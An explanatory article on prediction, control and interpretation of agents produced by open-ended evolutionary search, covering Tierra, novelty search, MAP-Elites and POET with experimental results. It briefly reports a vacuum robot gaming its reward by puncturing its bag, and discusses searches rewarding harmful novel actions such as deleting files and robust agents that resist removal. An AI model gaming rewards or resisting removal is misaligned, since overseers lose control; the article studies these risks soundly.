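# Controlling and understanding AI agents produced by open-ended evolution

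## What open-ended search is and why its products are hard to control

Open-ended search methods are computer search methods that keep producing new and learnable things without a fixed final goal. The products can be pictures, proofs or machine designs, but most of the safety questions concern agents, which are programs or neural networks that act in an environment (the world and task in which they are tested). The oldest form is open-ended evolution, which comes from artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce the inventiveness of biological evolution in software. In the late 2010s, machine-learning researchers began to adopt it as a way to build capable AI. Researchers have since added language models to the search process, and some current systems consist of agents that edit their own code. In each case a person designs the process and starts a run (one execution from given starting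 conditions and a given random seed) without specifying what it will produce.

### The evolutionary loop, with and without a target

An evolutionary loop starts with a population of candidates. The program copies them with random errors (variation), and a rule picks which copies become parents in the next round (selection). Copies mostly resemble their parents (heritability), so useful changes accumulate. Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, name these three principles as the ones digital evolution shares with biological evolution.

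Richard Dawkins wrote the best-known toy example in 1986. His program started with 28 random characters, made many copies with small errors, kept the copy that most resembled the line METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, and repeated the process from that copy. Typing at random has about one chance in 10^40 of producing the line on each try. The program reached it in 43 generations, passing through strings such as MELDINLS IT ISWPRKE Z WECSEL.

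The weasel program is a directed search because it optimises one stated objective, resemblance to a known phrase. Most machine learning is also directed search, with a score as the objective. Dawkins warned that his example is misleading in this respect, because natural evolution has no distant target and selects only for immediate survival and reproduction.

Tierra, a system built by the ecologist Thomas Ray, evolved computer programs without a set target and without scoring them for being clever or unusual. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) complained that most evolutionary simulations fix the genes and the selection criteria beforehand, so the organisms are not "free to invent their own fitness functions". He wrote a single ancestor program of 80 machine instructions that only copied itself, and placed it in memory with room for about 60,000 instructions. Copies competed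 for memory and processor time, random errors altered them, and the system removed the oldest programs and those that made the most errors.

Ray reports in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that tens of thousands of distinct self-copying programs evolved from that one ancestor. Parasites appeared, then hosts immune to them, then parasites that got around the immunity. Hyper-parasites used the parasites' processor time to copy themselves and drove the parasites extinct. The hyper-parasites' descendants could reproduce only in cooperative groups, which cheats then invaded. Like other systems of its kind, Tierra eventually stops producing anything new. Researchers don't yet know whether any artificial system can keep inventing indefinitely, and the answer depends on what counts as new.

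### Novelty and learnability

The most widely used definition now comes from Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They consider a system that produces a sequence of artifacts in front of an observer. An artifact can be anything the system makes, such as an agent, an environment, or a pair of both. The observer tries to predict later artifacts from the ones seen so far, and a loss function fixed in advance measures the error. L(t, T) is the expected error when an observer who has seen everything up to time t predicts the artifact at a later time T. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold.

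**Novelty:** for every t and every T > t there is some T′ > T with L(t, T′) > L(t, T).

**Learnability:** for every T and all t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T).

The novelty condition holds the observer's knowledge fixed at time t. For any later artifact, there must be a still later one, not necessarily the next, that is harder to predict from that knowledge. The learnability condition requires that an observer who has seen more of the history can better predict the same artifact. Hughes and colleagues illustrate both conditions with a student reading another laboratory's papers. If the student knows only Newtonian mechanics, Maxwell's equations are hard to predict and quantum mechanics is harder, but reading each paper helps the student predict the next.

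Television static shows why the definition requires both novelty and learnability. Once an observer has gradually learned the distribution of uniform random static, every future frame is equally unpredictable, so the static is not novel. If a remote control occasionally switches the television to a new, arbitrary distribution, each switch can bring a surprise. But past channels carry no information about the next one, so a longer history does not reduce the observer's error and the sequence is not learnable. This matters in practice because learning agents rewarded only for surprise tend to seek out random noise.

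Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer and on how long they watch. An oracle that already knew perfect play at Go would find nothing novel in a Go program that keeps improving by playing against itself. An average player would eventually stop learning from the program, sooner than an expert would. AdA, a DeepMind agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants in a simulated 3D world, kept showing observers new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off, so Hughes and colleagues class it as open-ended over that horizon.

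When people can no longer understand what a system produces, they can no longer learn from it, so it stops being open-ended for human observers, but the software does not stop running at that point. Meeting the two conditions also does not guarantee that a search has looked everywhere. Hughes and colleagues cite strategies that amateurs could learn and that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, a self-taught Go program of superhuman strength.

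Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, adopt the definition for their analysis of risks. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that it leaves out improvement: an agent can turn out novel and learnable behaviour for ever without getting better at anything. They propose to measure how much an agent must know about its environment to earn a given reward. Their "bit-equivalent" of a reward level ρ is the smallest amount of information about the environment that suffices, on average, to choose an action worth at least ρ:

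B(ρ) = the minimum of I(θ; A) over all ways of choosing an action A whose expected reward is at least ρ,

where θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment and I for mutual information. An environment is open-ended, on this account, if some agent can make its average bit-equivalent grow in proportion to time. A choice among ten slot machines fails the test however rich the feedback, since naming the best of ten takes at most log 10, about 3.3 bits. An environment that passes has infinitely many switches, each of which adds an unknown amount to the reward. The amounts average −1, so flipping switches blindly loses, and there are always further good ones to find.

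The objection seems right, and the television example does not answer it. But Zhu and Van Roy have worked out their alternative only for repeated one-step choices of this sort, which are very different from a population of evolving agents, so the older definition is still the usable one. Neither definition has a term for what the designer wanted. Hughes and colleagues' version includes human interests only through the features that the loss function measures, while Zhu and Van Roy's uses whatever reward the environment gives.

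### Three levels of objective

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes three meanings of "goal". The *ideal objective* is what the experimenter hopes to get, including the usually unstated wish that nobody is harmed. The *explicit incentive* is the pressure the algorithm actually applies when it keeps some candidates and discards others. The *agent incentive* is what an evolved agent itself pursues, once the search produces agents that can learn.

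Even in directed search, the explicit incentive can diverge from the ideal objective. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, rewarded for collecting dirt, that punctures its own bag and collects the same dirt repeatedly. That reward was an attempt to describe the job, whereas in open-ended search the explicit incentive is often only a guess about which conditions will produce the desired result. For example, a designer who hopes for intelligence may select for survival and reproduction. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy or a body that allocates research funds, and they infer that open-ended search will be harder to control because the designer's influence is so indirect. They base this on the structure of the situation rather than on an experiment that measured the difference, and they offer few confident recommendations.

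Their main example is biological evolution, which they treat as if its ideal objective had been to produce a beneficial general intelligence. Nobody set such an objective, but the pretence lets them compare evolution with an AI project. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce. It did not include intelligence, yet it led to human intelligence, which no engineer had matched by design when the three authors wrote in 2020. The agent incentives of humans are different again. People feel hunger and sexual desire, which tended to lead to descendants in the ancestral environment, but they do not set out to maximise their number of descendants. The link breaks when the environment changes. In rich countries, obesity and drug addiction kill more people than starvation does, and birth control lets people satisfy sexual desire without having children.

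People in industrialised societies have far fewer children than they could. For much of human history, women could have five to seven children over a lifetime, according to *The Global Decline in Human Fertility*, but fertility in societies that industrialised fell below replacement level within one or two generations. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* reports that behavioural ecologists have generally assumed people in such societies do not maximise reproductive fitness, although many early theorists examined whether small families might increase it in the long run.

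Birth control is a weaker explanation of the decline in fertility than its fame in AI safety suggests. *Cultural change beyond adoption dynamics* notes that fertility in Europe began to fall about two centuries before the contraceptive pill went on sale, and that it remains high in many parts of sub-Saharan Africa where modern contraception is available. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* sets out several competing hypotheses. One is that natural selection never shaped human minds to optimise family size, and contraception has separated sex from reproduction. Another is that parents put their resources into skills and knowledge, in which wage-labour markets allow almost unlimited investment. Which of these two is right makes little difference to the argument about incentives, because in both, people pursue something that once went together with having more descendants and no longer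 does.

Most writing on AI safety treats the gap between what evolution selects for and what evolved agents pursue as a hazard, which Sheth and colleagues illustrate with the human taste for sugar. Ecoffet and colleagues accept the hazard but also see benefits in the gap. Reason evolved because it helped people reproduce, but it also let them examine their own desires and build institutions for other ends. In a society organised to maximise reproduction, love, justice, creativity and intellectual work would mostly disappear as inefficiencies. Much of what people value therefore exists because human incentives diverged from evolution's, and a designer might even want agents that develop goals beyond those they were selected for.

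They do not claim that this would happen by itself. They contrast it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's capability and goals are independent, so a superintelligent system could devote itself to manufacturing paperclips while fully understanding how pointless that is. If moral truths exist and reasoning can discover them, evolved agents might be more likely to arrive at values like ours, but Ecoffet and colleagues note that philosophers dispute the premise. Human evolution is also weak evidence that another open-ended search would turn out well, because it is a single case and the people who judge it a success are its products. Someone running an open-ended search is instead in the position of the selection process, and birth control is a plain failure by that process's measure, which is reproduction.

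### Prediction, control and interpretation

Keeping such a system under control can mean at least three things: predicting what a run will produce, controlling the run by confining its products or steering it towards certain ones, and interpreting a finished agent to explain how it works. Hughes and colleagues treat understanding and guiding as separate problems, because even an overseer who understood every artifact would still face a process that often has no well-defined objective to adjust. Sheth and colleagues likewise list unpredictability, control and traceability as distinct risks, and they derive unpredictability from the novelty condition.

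Ray designed Tierra to confine its evolving programs, and this worked even though he failed to predict what would evolve. He told the University of Delaware's Messenger that he "had no idea" Tierra would produce its parasites, immune hosts and hyper-parasites. He feared that programs evolving in real machine code might turn into viruses that nobody could eradicate because they would keep changing. He therefore ran them only on a simulated computer with its own machine language, so that the real computer handled them merely as data.

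Ray could also interpret what evolved. He could read any program's instructions without disturbing the run, so he could inspect how the parasites worked after they had appeared. A Tierran jump instruction sends the processor to the nearest stretch of code that matches a short pattern, rather than to a numerical address. Ray borrowed this idea from the way protein molecules find each other by shape, in order to make the language more evolvable. But the nearest match can lie inside a neighbouring program, so a program with the right pattern can run its neighbour's code. Ray had not foreseen that his design would make this possible.

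Breeding shows that people can control an outcome without understanding how it comes about. Ecoffet and colleagues cite an experiment in which breeders selected foxes for tameness and had tame foxes within 30 generations, without needing to know what had changed in the animals' brains. Attempts at control can also fail outright. The cane toads that people released in Australia caused ecological havoc and did not solve the problem they were meant to solve.

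Ray's success at reading his creatures' code is unlikely to carry over to larger systems. His ancestor had 80 instructions, and the smallest of its descendants had 22. An evolved neural network has no such list of instructions to read. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that the usual methods for interpreting networks often need manual analysis and suit particular architectures. An open-ended search may invent an architecture that nobody has seen before. The nearest precedent for interpreting one is neuroscience, where the effort to reverse-engineer the human brain is unfinished.

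## Deciding whether to reward difference or progress towards a goal

An evolutionary search usually favours the candidates that come closest to a goal. It can instead ignore the goal and breed from the candidates whose behaviour differs most from that of earlier candidates. In some experiments, this method reached the goal far more often than selecting for progress towards it. It also makes control harder in one respect, because the explicit incentive no longer includes anything the designer wants.

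### Deception

The argument for ignoring a goal starts from deception, which occurs when the score falls on the way to the solution. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) illustrates this with the Chinese finger trap. The goal is to free both fingers, but pulling them apart doesn't work, and they must first be pushed together. A search that scored each move by the distance between the fingers would reject that necessary push.

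That move is a stepping stone, an intermediate result that makes a later one reachable but doesn't resemble it. Selection by score removes stepping stones that score badly. The population then gathers at a local optimum, where every small change makes the score worse even though much better solutions exist elsewhere.

Engineers can try to fix this by protecting unusual candidates from competition, combining several scores, or leading the population through a series of graded tasks. Lehman and Stanley object that the first two methods still guide the search with measures that may be misleading. Graded tasks work only if the engineer knows the intermediate steps beforehand, which is unlikely when the goal is ambitious.

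They loosely define a deceptive problem as one that a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not solve in a reasonable time. By that definition, an engineer often cannot tell whether a problem is deceptive without trying a directed search on it.

### How novelty search works

Novelty search replaces the score with a measure of difference and keeps the rest of the evolutionary loop unchanged. The designer first chooses a behaviour description, the list of numbers the program uses to measure how different two agents' behaviours are. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used only the two coordinates of its final position. Two robots that finish in the same place therefore count as identical, whatever routes they took.

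The program also keeps an archive of earlier agents whose behaviour was very new when they appeared. To score a new agent x, it looks through the archive and the current population for the k agents whose behaviour is closest to x's, and averages the distances:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the nearest neighbours, and dist is a distance the designer chooses. A high ρ means few earlier agents did anything similar. The agents with the highest ρ become parents, and any agent whose ρ exceeds a threshold enters the archive.

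Suppose that k is 3 and that earlier robots finished at (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (8, 2). The goal is at (2, 4), behind a wall. Robot A finishes at (2, 2), stuck just below the wall. Its three nearest neighbours are 1, 1 and 1.41 units away, so its novelty, the mean of these distances, is 1.14. Robot B finishes at (5, 6), where its nearest neighbours are 5, 5.66 and 5.83 units away, so its novelty is 5.50. A directed search would breed from A because it is 2 units from the goal and B is 3.6 units from it, whereas novelty search would breed from B.

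With a threshold of 3, B also enters the archive, while A drops out of the population and is not recorded. A later robot that finishes at (5, 5) scores 3.41, but would have scored 4.75 if B were not in the archive. Each discovery lowers the reward for similar behaviour and so pushes the population towards places it has not yet reached. The program compares agents with the goal only to determine when to stop.

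Lehman and Stanley expect this pressure to lead from simple behaviours to complicated ones. A simulated two-legged robot falls over in its early attempts, and each new way of falling earns a reward. Once the search has used up the easy ways to fall, the robot can only do something different by staying upright for longer. Lehman and Stanley ran novelty search on top of NEAT, an algorithm that starts with small neural networks and gradually adds nodes and connections, so simple behaviours tend to come first.

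### The maze experiments

The main test used two mazes with dead ends that led close to the goal. A neural network steered a simulated robot using six distance sensors and a compass that pointed to the goal. Lehman and Stanley ran NEAT 40 times on each maze under each of three selection rules: closeness to the goal at the end of the trial, novelty, and chance. All other settings were the same, and each run could test up to 250,000 robots.

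On the easier maze, goal-directed search and novelty search both succeeded in every run, but novelty search needed an average of 18,274 evaluations, compared with 56,334 for goal-directed search. Random selection succeeded in 21 runs. On the harder maze, novelty search found the goal in 39 of 40 runs. Goal-directed search, which selects for closeness to the goal, found it in 3 runs, no better than random selection, which found it in 4.

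The average gap was smaller for the two-legged robot, which had to walk as far as it could in 15 simulated seconds. Over 50 runs, walkers from novelty search averaged 4.04 metres, against 2.88 metres for those from goal-directed search. The best walker from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, and the best from goal-directed search covered 6.8. Novelty search also produced smaller networks, which are generally easier to understand. Its solutions to the easier maze averaged about 25 connections, against about 67 for the goal-directed solutions.

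Lehman and Stanley then removed two walls of the harder maze, so that robots could drive out into the empty space around it. Novelty search now found the goal in only 5 of 100 runs and goal-directed search in 2, which is not a significant difference. Outside the maze there are endless new places to finish, and a robot can reach them without learning to navigate corridors. Novelty search's original success therefore depended on the walls as well as on the selection rule.

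Other researchers have obtained similar results on the enclosed mazes. Lehman and Stanley report that Jean-Baptiste Mouret replicated their results in 2009 with a different evolutionary algorithm. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), novelty search succeeded in 49 runs on the easier maze and 48 on the harder one, but in only 39 and 24 runs on two even harder mazes.

Results are less consistent outside mazes. In the Santa Fe Trail, a standard test with a reputation for deceptiveness, an evolved program guides an artificial ant along a trail of food. Lehman and Stanley cite their own work in which novelty search beat the usual objective on an artificial-ant benchmark. *Novelty-based Fitness* compares three ways of rewarding novelty on the Santa Fe Trail with counting the food eaten, and counting food gave better overall performance. That comparison also measured how well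 the programs performed on trails they weren't trained on, so the two results may differ partly because they used different standards of success.

### The case against ambitious goals

Lehman and Stanley argue more broadly in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* that "the more ambitious the objective is, the less informative the gradient" will be. An ambitious goal is many steps away, and the early steps need not resemble it. A score that measures resemblance to the goal is then least useful at the start, when the search most needs direction. Photosynthesis, flight and human intelligence all evolved without being targets. Lehman and Stanley claim that a search can also use information unrelated to the goal, but they warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" than objective-based search.

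Much of the evidence beyond robots comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor picks the appealing images from a set, and the software returns mutated offspring. Visitors can also publish an image for others to continue from. The paper *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues) presents this kind of breeding as a natural choice where quality is subjective or hard to express formally. A small evolved network computes each picture by taking the coordinates of a point and returning its brightness. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (Huizinga, Stanley and Clune, 2017) examines how such networks are organised inside.

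Picbreeder, a website where users bred images, had no overall target. Its best-known image, a skull, appeared after 74 generations, and the skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Users picked these ancestors because they liked them.

In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tested whether Picbreeder's software could reproduce images from the site when given them as targets. They chose six images and replaced the human visitor with a program that scored each candidate by its resemblance to the target. The program compared the grey level of each pixel and the changes between neighbouring pixels. They ran the search 20 times for each target, for up to 30,000 generations per run, with 150 candidates per generation instead of Picbreeder's 15.

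| Target image | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Connections in the original network | Average connections when re-evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | 75 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | 57 | – |

A run that aimed for the skull picture could evaluate 4.5 million candidates, whereas the 74 generations that first produced it contained about 1,100. Even the successful runs produced larger networks than the originals. Woolley and Stanley explain that a resemblance score rewards small local corrections, each of which adds structure, so the picture ends up as a patchwork of these corrections.

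To check whether a bad score was to blame, the experimenters gave the program the right network structure for the simplest image and left it only the five connection strengths to adjust, and 19 of 20 runs succeeded. They also argue that a more accurate comparison would have done worse, because the ancestors of the original eye looked nothing like an eye for about seven generations, and a stricter measure of resemblance would have eliminated them even sooner. This argument is convincing for any score that compares a candidate with the finished picture. A score that estimated how many mutations separate a candidate from the target might do better, but nobody knows how to write one without already knowing which mutations lead there.

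The experiment is weaker evidence for rewarding difference because Picbreeder's visitors selected by taste rather than for difference, and a person can see promise in a shape that no program in the experiment could recognise. Woolley and Stanley answer that human insight cannot be the whole explanation, because even a person who sets out to breed the skull again from scratch will find it virtually impossible. That answer also weakens their own case, since it means that someone who needs a skull cannot get one from Picbreeder either.

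People who distrust histories of serendipity also object that the skull is famous because it turned out well, and that a list of happy accidents leaves out the lines of breeding that led nowhere. Woolley and Stanley accept that the software found the skull only once, but they consider the important result to be the steady supply of recognisable pictures, including a car, a dolphin, a penguin and several butterflies. That is a reasonable standard for someone who would be glad of any good picture. To call the process efficient, one would also have to count the sessions that produced nothing worth keeping. The maze experiments do not have this weakness, because their results include the failed runs.

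### Quality diversity as a compromise

A designer can also reward both difference and progress by using quality diversity, a family of searches that keep the best agent found for each of many kinds of behaviour. The standard example is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015.

MAP-Elites needs a behaviour description and a quality score. For a walking robot, the description might be the length of its stride and the share of time its feet spend on the ground, and the quality might be its speed. The program divides the range of each number into intervals, which produces a grid of cells. It fills some cells with random robots to begin with, and then repeats a short cycle:

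1. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a mutated copy of the robot in it.
2. Test the copy, and use its stride and foot contact to find its cell.
3. Put the copy in that cell if the cell is empty or if the copy is faster than the robot already there. Otherwise discard it.

A slow hopping robot survives in this scheme as long as no other hopper of its kind is faster. It never has to compete with the fast walkers, so it remains available as a stepping stone. A mutated descendant of the hopper can also land in a different cell, where it may beat a walker that had stopped improving. An older method, novelty search with local competition, has a similar effect without a grid. It rewards an agent for being novel and for outperforming the agents that behave most like it, as *Quality Diversity Through Surprise* (2018) describes.

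Combining a reward for novelty with one for progress towards the objective can slow the search. In Mouret's maze experiments, according to Lehman and Stanley, novelty alone found solutions fastest, though the combination found more exact ones. A grid also grows quickly as features are added. With ten intervals for each feature, two features make 100 cells and six make a million, so the designer has to choose which few features to include.

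### What counts as different

Critics object mainly to that decision, which they say reintroduces the goal indirectly. Someone who hopes a maze robot will end up in a particular place would naturally choose to compare robots by their final positions. Lehman and Stanley justify their choice in nearly those terms, saying that what matters is reaching a certain location.

*Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* (Kistemaker and Whiteson, 2011) measures how much novelty search depends on the way candidates' behaviour is described. It proposes that candidates should get the same description if they have similar prospects, where a candidate's prospects are the probability that it will have a descendant of a given fitness after a given number of generations.

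Their simplest test was a grid of 100 by 100 cells on which a point had to travel from one corner to the opposite one. When the point's exact position described its behaviour, novelty search took 63,440 evaluations on average. They then folded the grid along the diagonal from start to goal, so that each cell shared a description with its mirror image, from which the goal was just as easy to reach. The average fell to 27,427. Next they folded the grid along the other diagonal. This left the same number of distinct behaviours, but cells near the goal now shared descriptions with cells near the start. Reaching the goal no longer counted as new, and only 6 of 70 runs reached it.

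A designer can rarely calculate prospects in a real problem, and Kistemaker and Whiteson conclude that finding a good description may be as hard as solving the problem. They find it ironic that a method meant to work independently of fitness relies on knowledge so closely tied to it. But they point out that the designer needs to know only which features matter, whereas someone writing a series of graded scores must also know how they matter. Crude knowledge can be enough. When Lehman and Stanley divided the harder maze into 16 squares and recorded only which square each robot ended in, the search still found the goal, but took about three times as many evaluations. When they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, 11 of 40 runs succeeded.

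The objection is right that novelty search is not free of goals. By choosing how to describe behaviour, the designer gives the search a direction, though a much vaguer one than a score would give.

Large behaviour spaces are a more serious problem. Gomes (2013) notes that novelty search may spend much of its effort on regions that are new but unfruitful. Kistemaker and Whiteson deliberately produced this failure in a task where one point had to reach the corner. They added three irrelevant points and included all four in the description of behaviour. With two million evaluations allowed, 29 of 70 runs failed. Another test used a task with a much larger space of possible solutions than the early mazes. Selecting for novelty alone gave no advantage over selecting for fitness, although novelty helped a fitness-based search keep its population varied.

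Lehman and Stanley had seemed to show the opposite. They described each robot by its position at 200 moments, which makes 400 numbers, and the search solved the harder maze about as quickly as before. They attributed this to NEAT trying simple networks first. Another explanation, from Kistemaker and Whiteson, is that a robot's earlier positions in that maze largely determine where it ends up, so the extra numbers add little new information. In the easier maze, where this link is weaker, they found that describing a robot by one position worked better than using eight. In a star-shaped maze with narrow corridors, eight positions worked better than one, and they could only speculate about the reason. The size of the description is therefore a poor guide to how hard the search will be. Gomes's experiments with robot swarms still suggest keeping the description simple, since a short summary of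 a whole simulation was enough for novelty search to find good solutions to a resource-sharing task.

A more sceptical view is that novelty search only samples the space of behaviours evenly. The plots in Lehman and Stanley's paper are consistent with this, since finishing points from novelty search spread through the whole maze while those from goal-directed search cluster in dead ends. If novelty search provides only even coverage, its chance of success depends on how much of the space the solution fills, and it offers no special help in finding a rare behaviour in a large space.

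Covering the range of behaviours evenly is still hard, because many different networks produce the same behaviour. Picking networks at random therefore gives a very uneven sample of behaviours, and random selection solved the harder maze in only 4 of 40 runs. Novelty search may also help by favouring evolvable agents, those whose offspring tend to behave in varied ways. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* reports that researchers have observed this in several settings, although the reasons were unclear. The deflationary view explains the maze results well, including the sharp drop in performance when the walls were removed. On that view, novelty search is a useful method for small, well-chosen spaces.

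### Difference that does harm

Rewarding difference also rewards harmful differences. Lehman and Stanley describe their measure for the walking robot as "entirely agnostic about what is good or bad", and a new way of falling over can receive as much reward as a good stride. A fall is harmless in a simulation, but an agent that can run code or spend money might do something new by deleting files that no earlier agent had touched. If the behaviour description captures the deletion, the search will reward the agent and store it in the archive as a starting point for others. MAP-Elites would also search for the most effective agent of that kind.

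The usual reply is to add a minimal criterion, a pass mark that an agent must meet to count. Kistemaker and Whiteson report that Lehman and Stanley later tried a version of novelty search in which an agent that misses the mark gets a novelty of zero. A pass mark can exclude harms that the designer has thought of and can test for, but a search that keeps looking for untried behaviour is quite likely to run into harms that the designer has not thought of.

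Directed search has a similar problem, as the vacuum cleaner that punctured its bag illustrates. But when agents are rewarded with a score, an overseer can look for problems by asking what the easiest way to raise it would be. That question doesn't help when agents are rewarded for difference, so the overseer has to worry about every difference that the description captures.

### Bets on an unforeseen future

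Another argument for diversity does not depend on any goal. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, argue that machine learning neglects situations that nobody foresaw. They borrow the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where one can attach probabilities to the possible outcomes, as with the roll of a die, and Knightian uncertainty, where one cannot because the possible events can't be listed beforehand.

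Most machine learning, they say, follows a strategy of "anticipate-and-train". Engineers collect problems, add variations they expect to occur, train one agent on all of them and release it into a world that keeps changing. Evolution follows "diversify-and-filter". It keeps producing different ways of living, each in effect a bet about the future, and those that fail die out. New species also change the conditions for their neighbours, so lineages keep facing new tests. A lineage that has survived many surprises is more likely than an untested one to survive the next. Their example is the zebra mussel, which travelled from Europe to the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s and spread rapidly in waters for which it had not evolved.

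Lehman and colleagues add that optimising an agent hard can make it more fragile, because it comes to rely on never meeting anything outside its training. They compare this with the mortgage crisis of 2007, when lenders had relied on models in which large numbers of borrowers could not default together. They also quote the economist Milton Friedman, who rejected the underlying distinction between risk and uncertainty and thought that people may be treated as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event.

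The argument rests on a comparison with biology, not on an experiment in which diverse agents coped better with surprises. It also supports novelty search less than it may seem to, because novelty search supplies only the diversity. In evolution, the robustness comes from a filter that kills off failures over long periods. A laboratory that wanted the same benefit would have to expose its agents to real surprises and accept the losses. The filter also selects for persistence, even when this causes problems for others. Zebra mussels, for example, clog water pipes and have displaced native species, and people have not been able to get rid of them. A similarly robust agent might also be hard to remove.

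*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes a milder version of this argument. On its account, a designer needs both goal-directed optimisation, which is the right method for well-defined problems, and open-ended novelty, which supplies new building blocks and objectives for that optimisation to exploit.

### When each choice is better supported

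Rewarding progress towards a goal works better when small improvements in the score lead to the solution, or when a rough solution already exists and needs tuning. Novelty search does not reward refining an agent that has already reached the goal, and Lehman and Stanley recommend handing its most promising results to a directed search. A goal is also hard to avoid when the designer needs one particular product, although the Picbreeder experiment suggests that naming the product may not be enough to get it. Deception is difficult to recognise in advance, so it makes sense to try a directed search first and change the selection rule if many runs get stuck in the same place.

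The evidence for rewarding difference is strongest where directed search fails and the environment limits what an agent can do, as maze walls or a robot's joints do. The designer must also be able to name a few features of behaviour that matter, and failed trials must use few resources and do no harm. When the space of behaviours has no natural limits, results from the unenclosed maze suggest that neither rewarding difference nor rewarding progress will work well without further constraints.

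Recent work has not changed this picture much. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) still uses deceptive mazes as a standard test, and tries to share discoveries between pairs of mazes with different starting points, targets or layouts. Its maze tasks leave out the objective, so they do not show whether an objective would have done better. More ambitious systems usually combine the two rewards. POET, a 2019 system that invents obstacle courses for simulated walkers, solved courses that direct optimisation could not. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system whose agents rewrite their own code, did worse without its archive of earlier agents. Both select for performance as well as variety, so their results support keeping stepping stones but give little reason to drop the goal. For agents that act outside a simulation, the case for selecting on novelty alone is weak,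 because such a search involves carrying out new behaviours to learn what they do.

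## Building a search that invents its own tasks

Novelty search and quality diversity change the agents but keep the task fixed. A robot in a fixed maze can learn only the skills that maze requires, so a search meant to run indefinitely also needs new tasks, at a difficulty its agents can learn from. Coevolution can supply them by having a population of tasks and a population of agents change in response to each other. The designer then sets the rule for admitting tasks instead of choosing the tasks directly.

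POET invents its own tasks. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) tests it on a simulated two-legged walker that has to cross two-dimensional obstacle courses. POET stores each course with one agent that is trying to master it.

### The walker and its courses

Each agent is a small neural network. It takes in 24 numbers, ten from distance sensors and 14 about the position and movement of the body, and it drives the four motors in the walker's hips and knees. At each moment it earns

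130 × (distance moved forward) − 5 × (change in body angle) − 0.00035 × (motor force),

and it loses 100 points if it falls, which also ends the trial. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the far end with a score of 230 or more. Wang and colleagues picked that number because, from what they had observed, walkers above it moved reasonably efficiently.

A short list of numbers describes each course: the range of stump heights, the range of gap widths, the height and number of stairs, and the roughness of the ground. The program can mutate a course by changing a few of these numbers. A stored random seed fixes the exact layout.

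### One pass through the loop

A run starts with a single pair, a flat course and a network with random connection strengths. POET then repeats these steps, some of them only at intervals:

1. **Mutate courses.** POET finds the courses whose own agent scores at least 200. It picks parents among them at random and makes up to 512 altered copies.
2. **Filter the copies.** Each new course starts with a copy of its parent's agent. POET keeps the course only if this agent scores between 50 and 300 on it, so that the course is neither hopeless nor trivial.
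3. **Prefer the most novel.** POET scores the courses' lists of numbers as novelty search scores behaviour, using the five nearest present and past courses. It starts with the most novel course, gives it whichever existing agent does best there, and applies the 50-to-300 test again, because another course's agent may find it too easy. When the population exceeds its limit, the oldest courses leave.
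4. **Optimise the agents.** Each agent trains on its own course.
5. **Attempt transfers.** POET tests the agents on one another's courses. If a visiting agent beats the resident, a copy of the visitor takes the resident's place.

The paper describes step 3 in two ways. In the main text, POET admits the lowest-scoring acceptable courses first, but in the supplementary algorithm it ranks acceptable courses by novelty. The 2020 follow-up paper also describes selection by novelty.

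POET trains its agents with evolution strategies, a method that estimates from random trials how to adjust a network. Let θ be the agent's connection strengths and E(θ) its score on the course. The program draws n random directions ε₁ to εₙ, tries a slightly altered network in each direction, and updates

θ ← θ + α × (1/nσ) × [E(θ + σε₁)ε₁ + … + E(θ + σεₙ)εₙ],

where σ sets the size of the alterations and α the size of the update. Directions that scored well pull θ further towards themselves. In these experiments n was 512. Within each course, then, POET runs an ordinary directed search for a high score, and the pressure for novelty applies only to the courses.

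### From flat ground to stumps and back

In one run, the agent on a flat course learned to move forward in a crouch. At iteration 400, POET created a child of the flat course with small stumps. POET's thresholds imply that the crouching agent had scored at least 200 on the flat course and between 50 and 300 on the new one. It could move forward there but often stumbled. After several hundred more iterations, it had learned to stand up and jump over the stumps.

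At iteration 1,175, a transfer test placed a copy of this standing agent on the original flat course, where it replaced the crouching one. With further training it reached a score of 349. Wang and colleagues also trained the crouching agent only on the flat course for 3,000 iterations. It reached only 309 and never found the better gait, so the stumps had been a stepping stone to better walking on flat ground.

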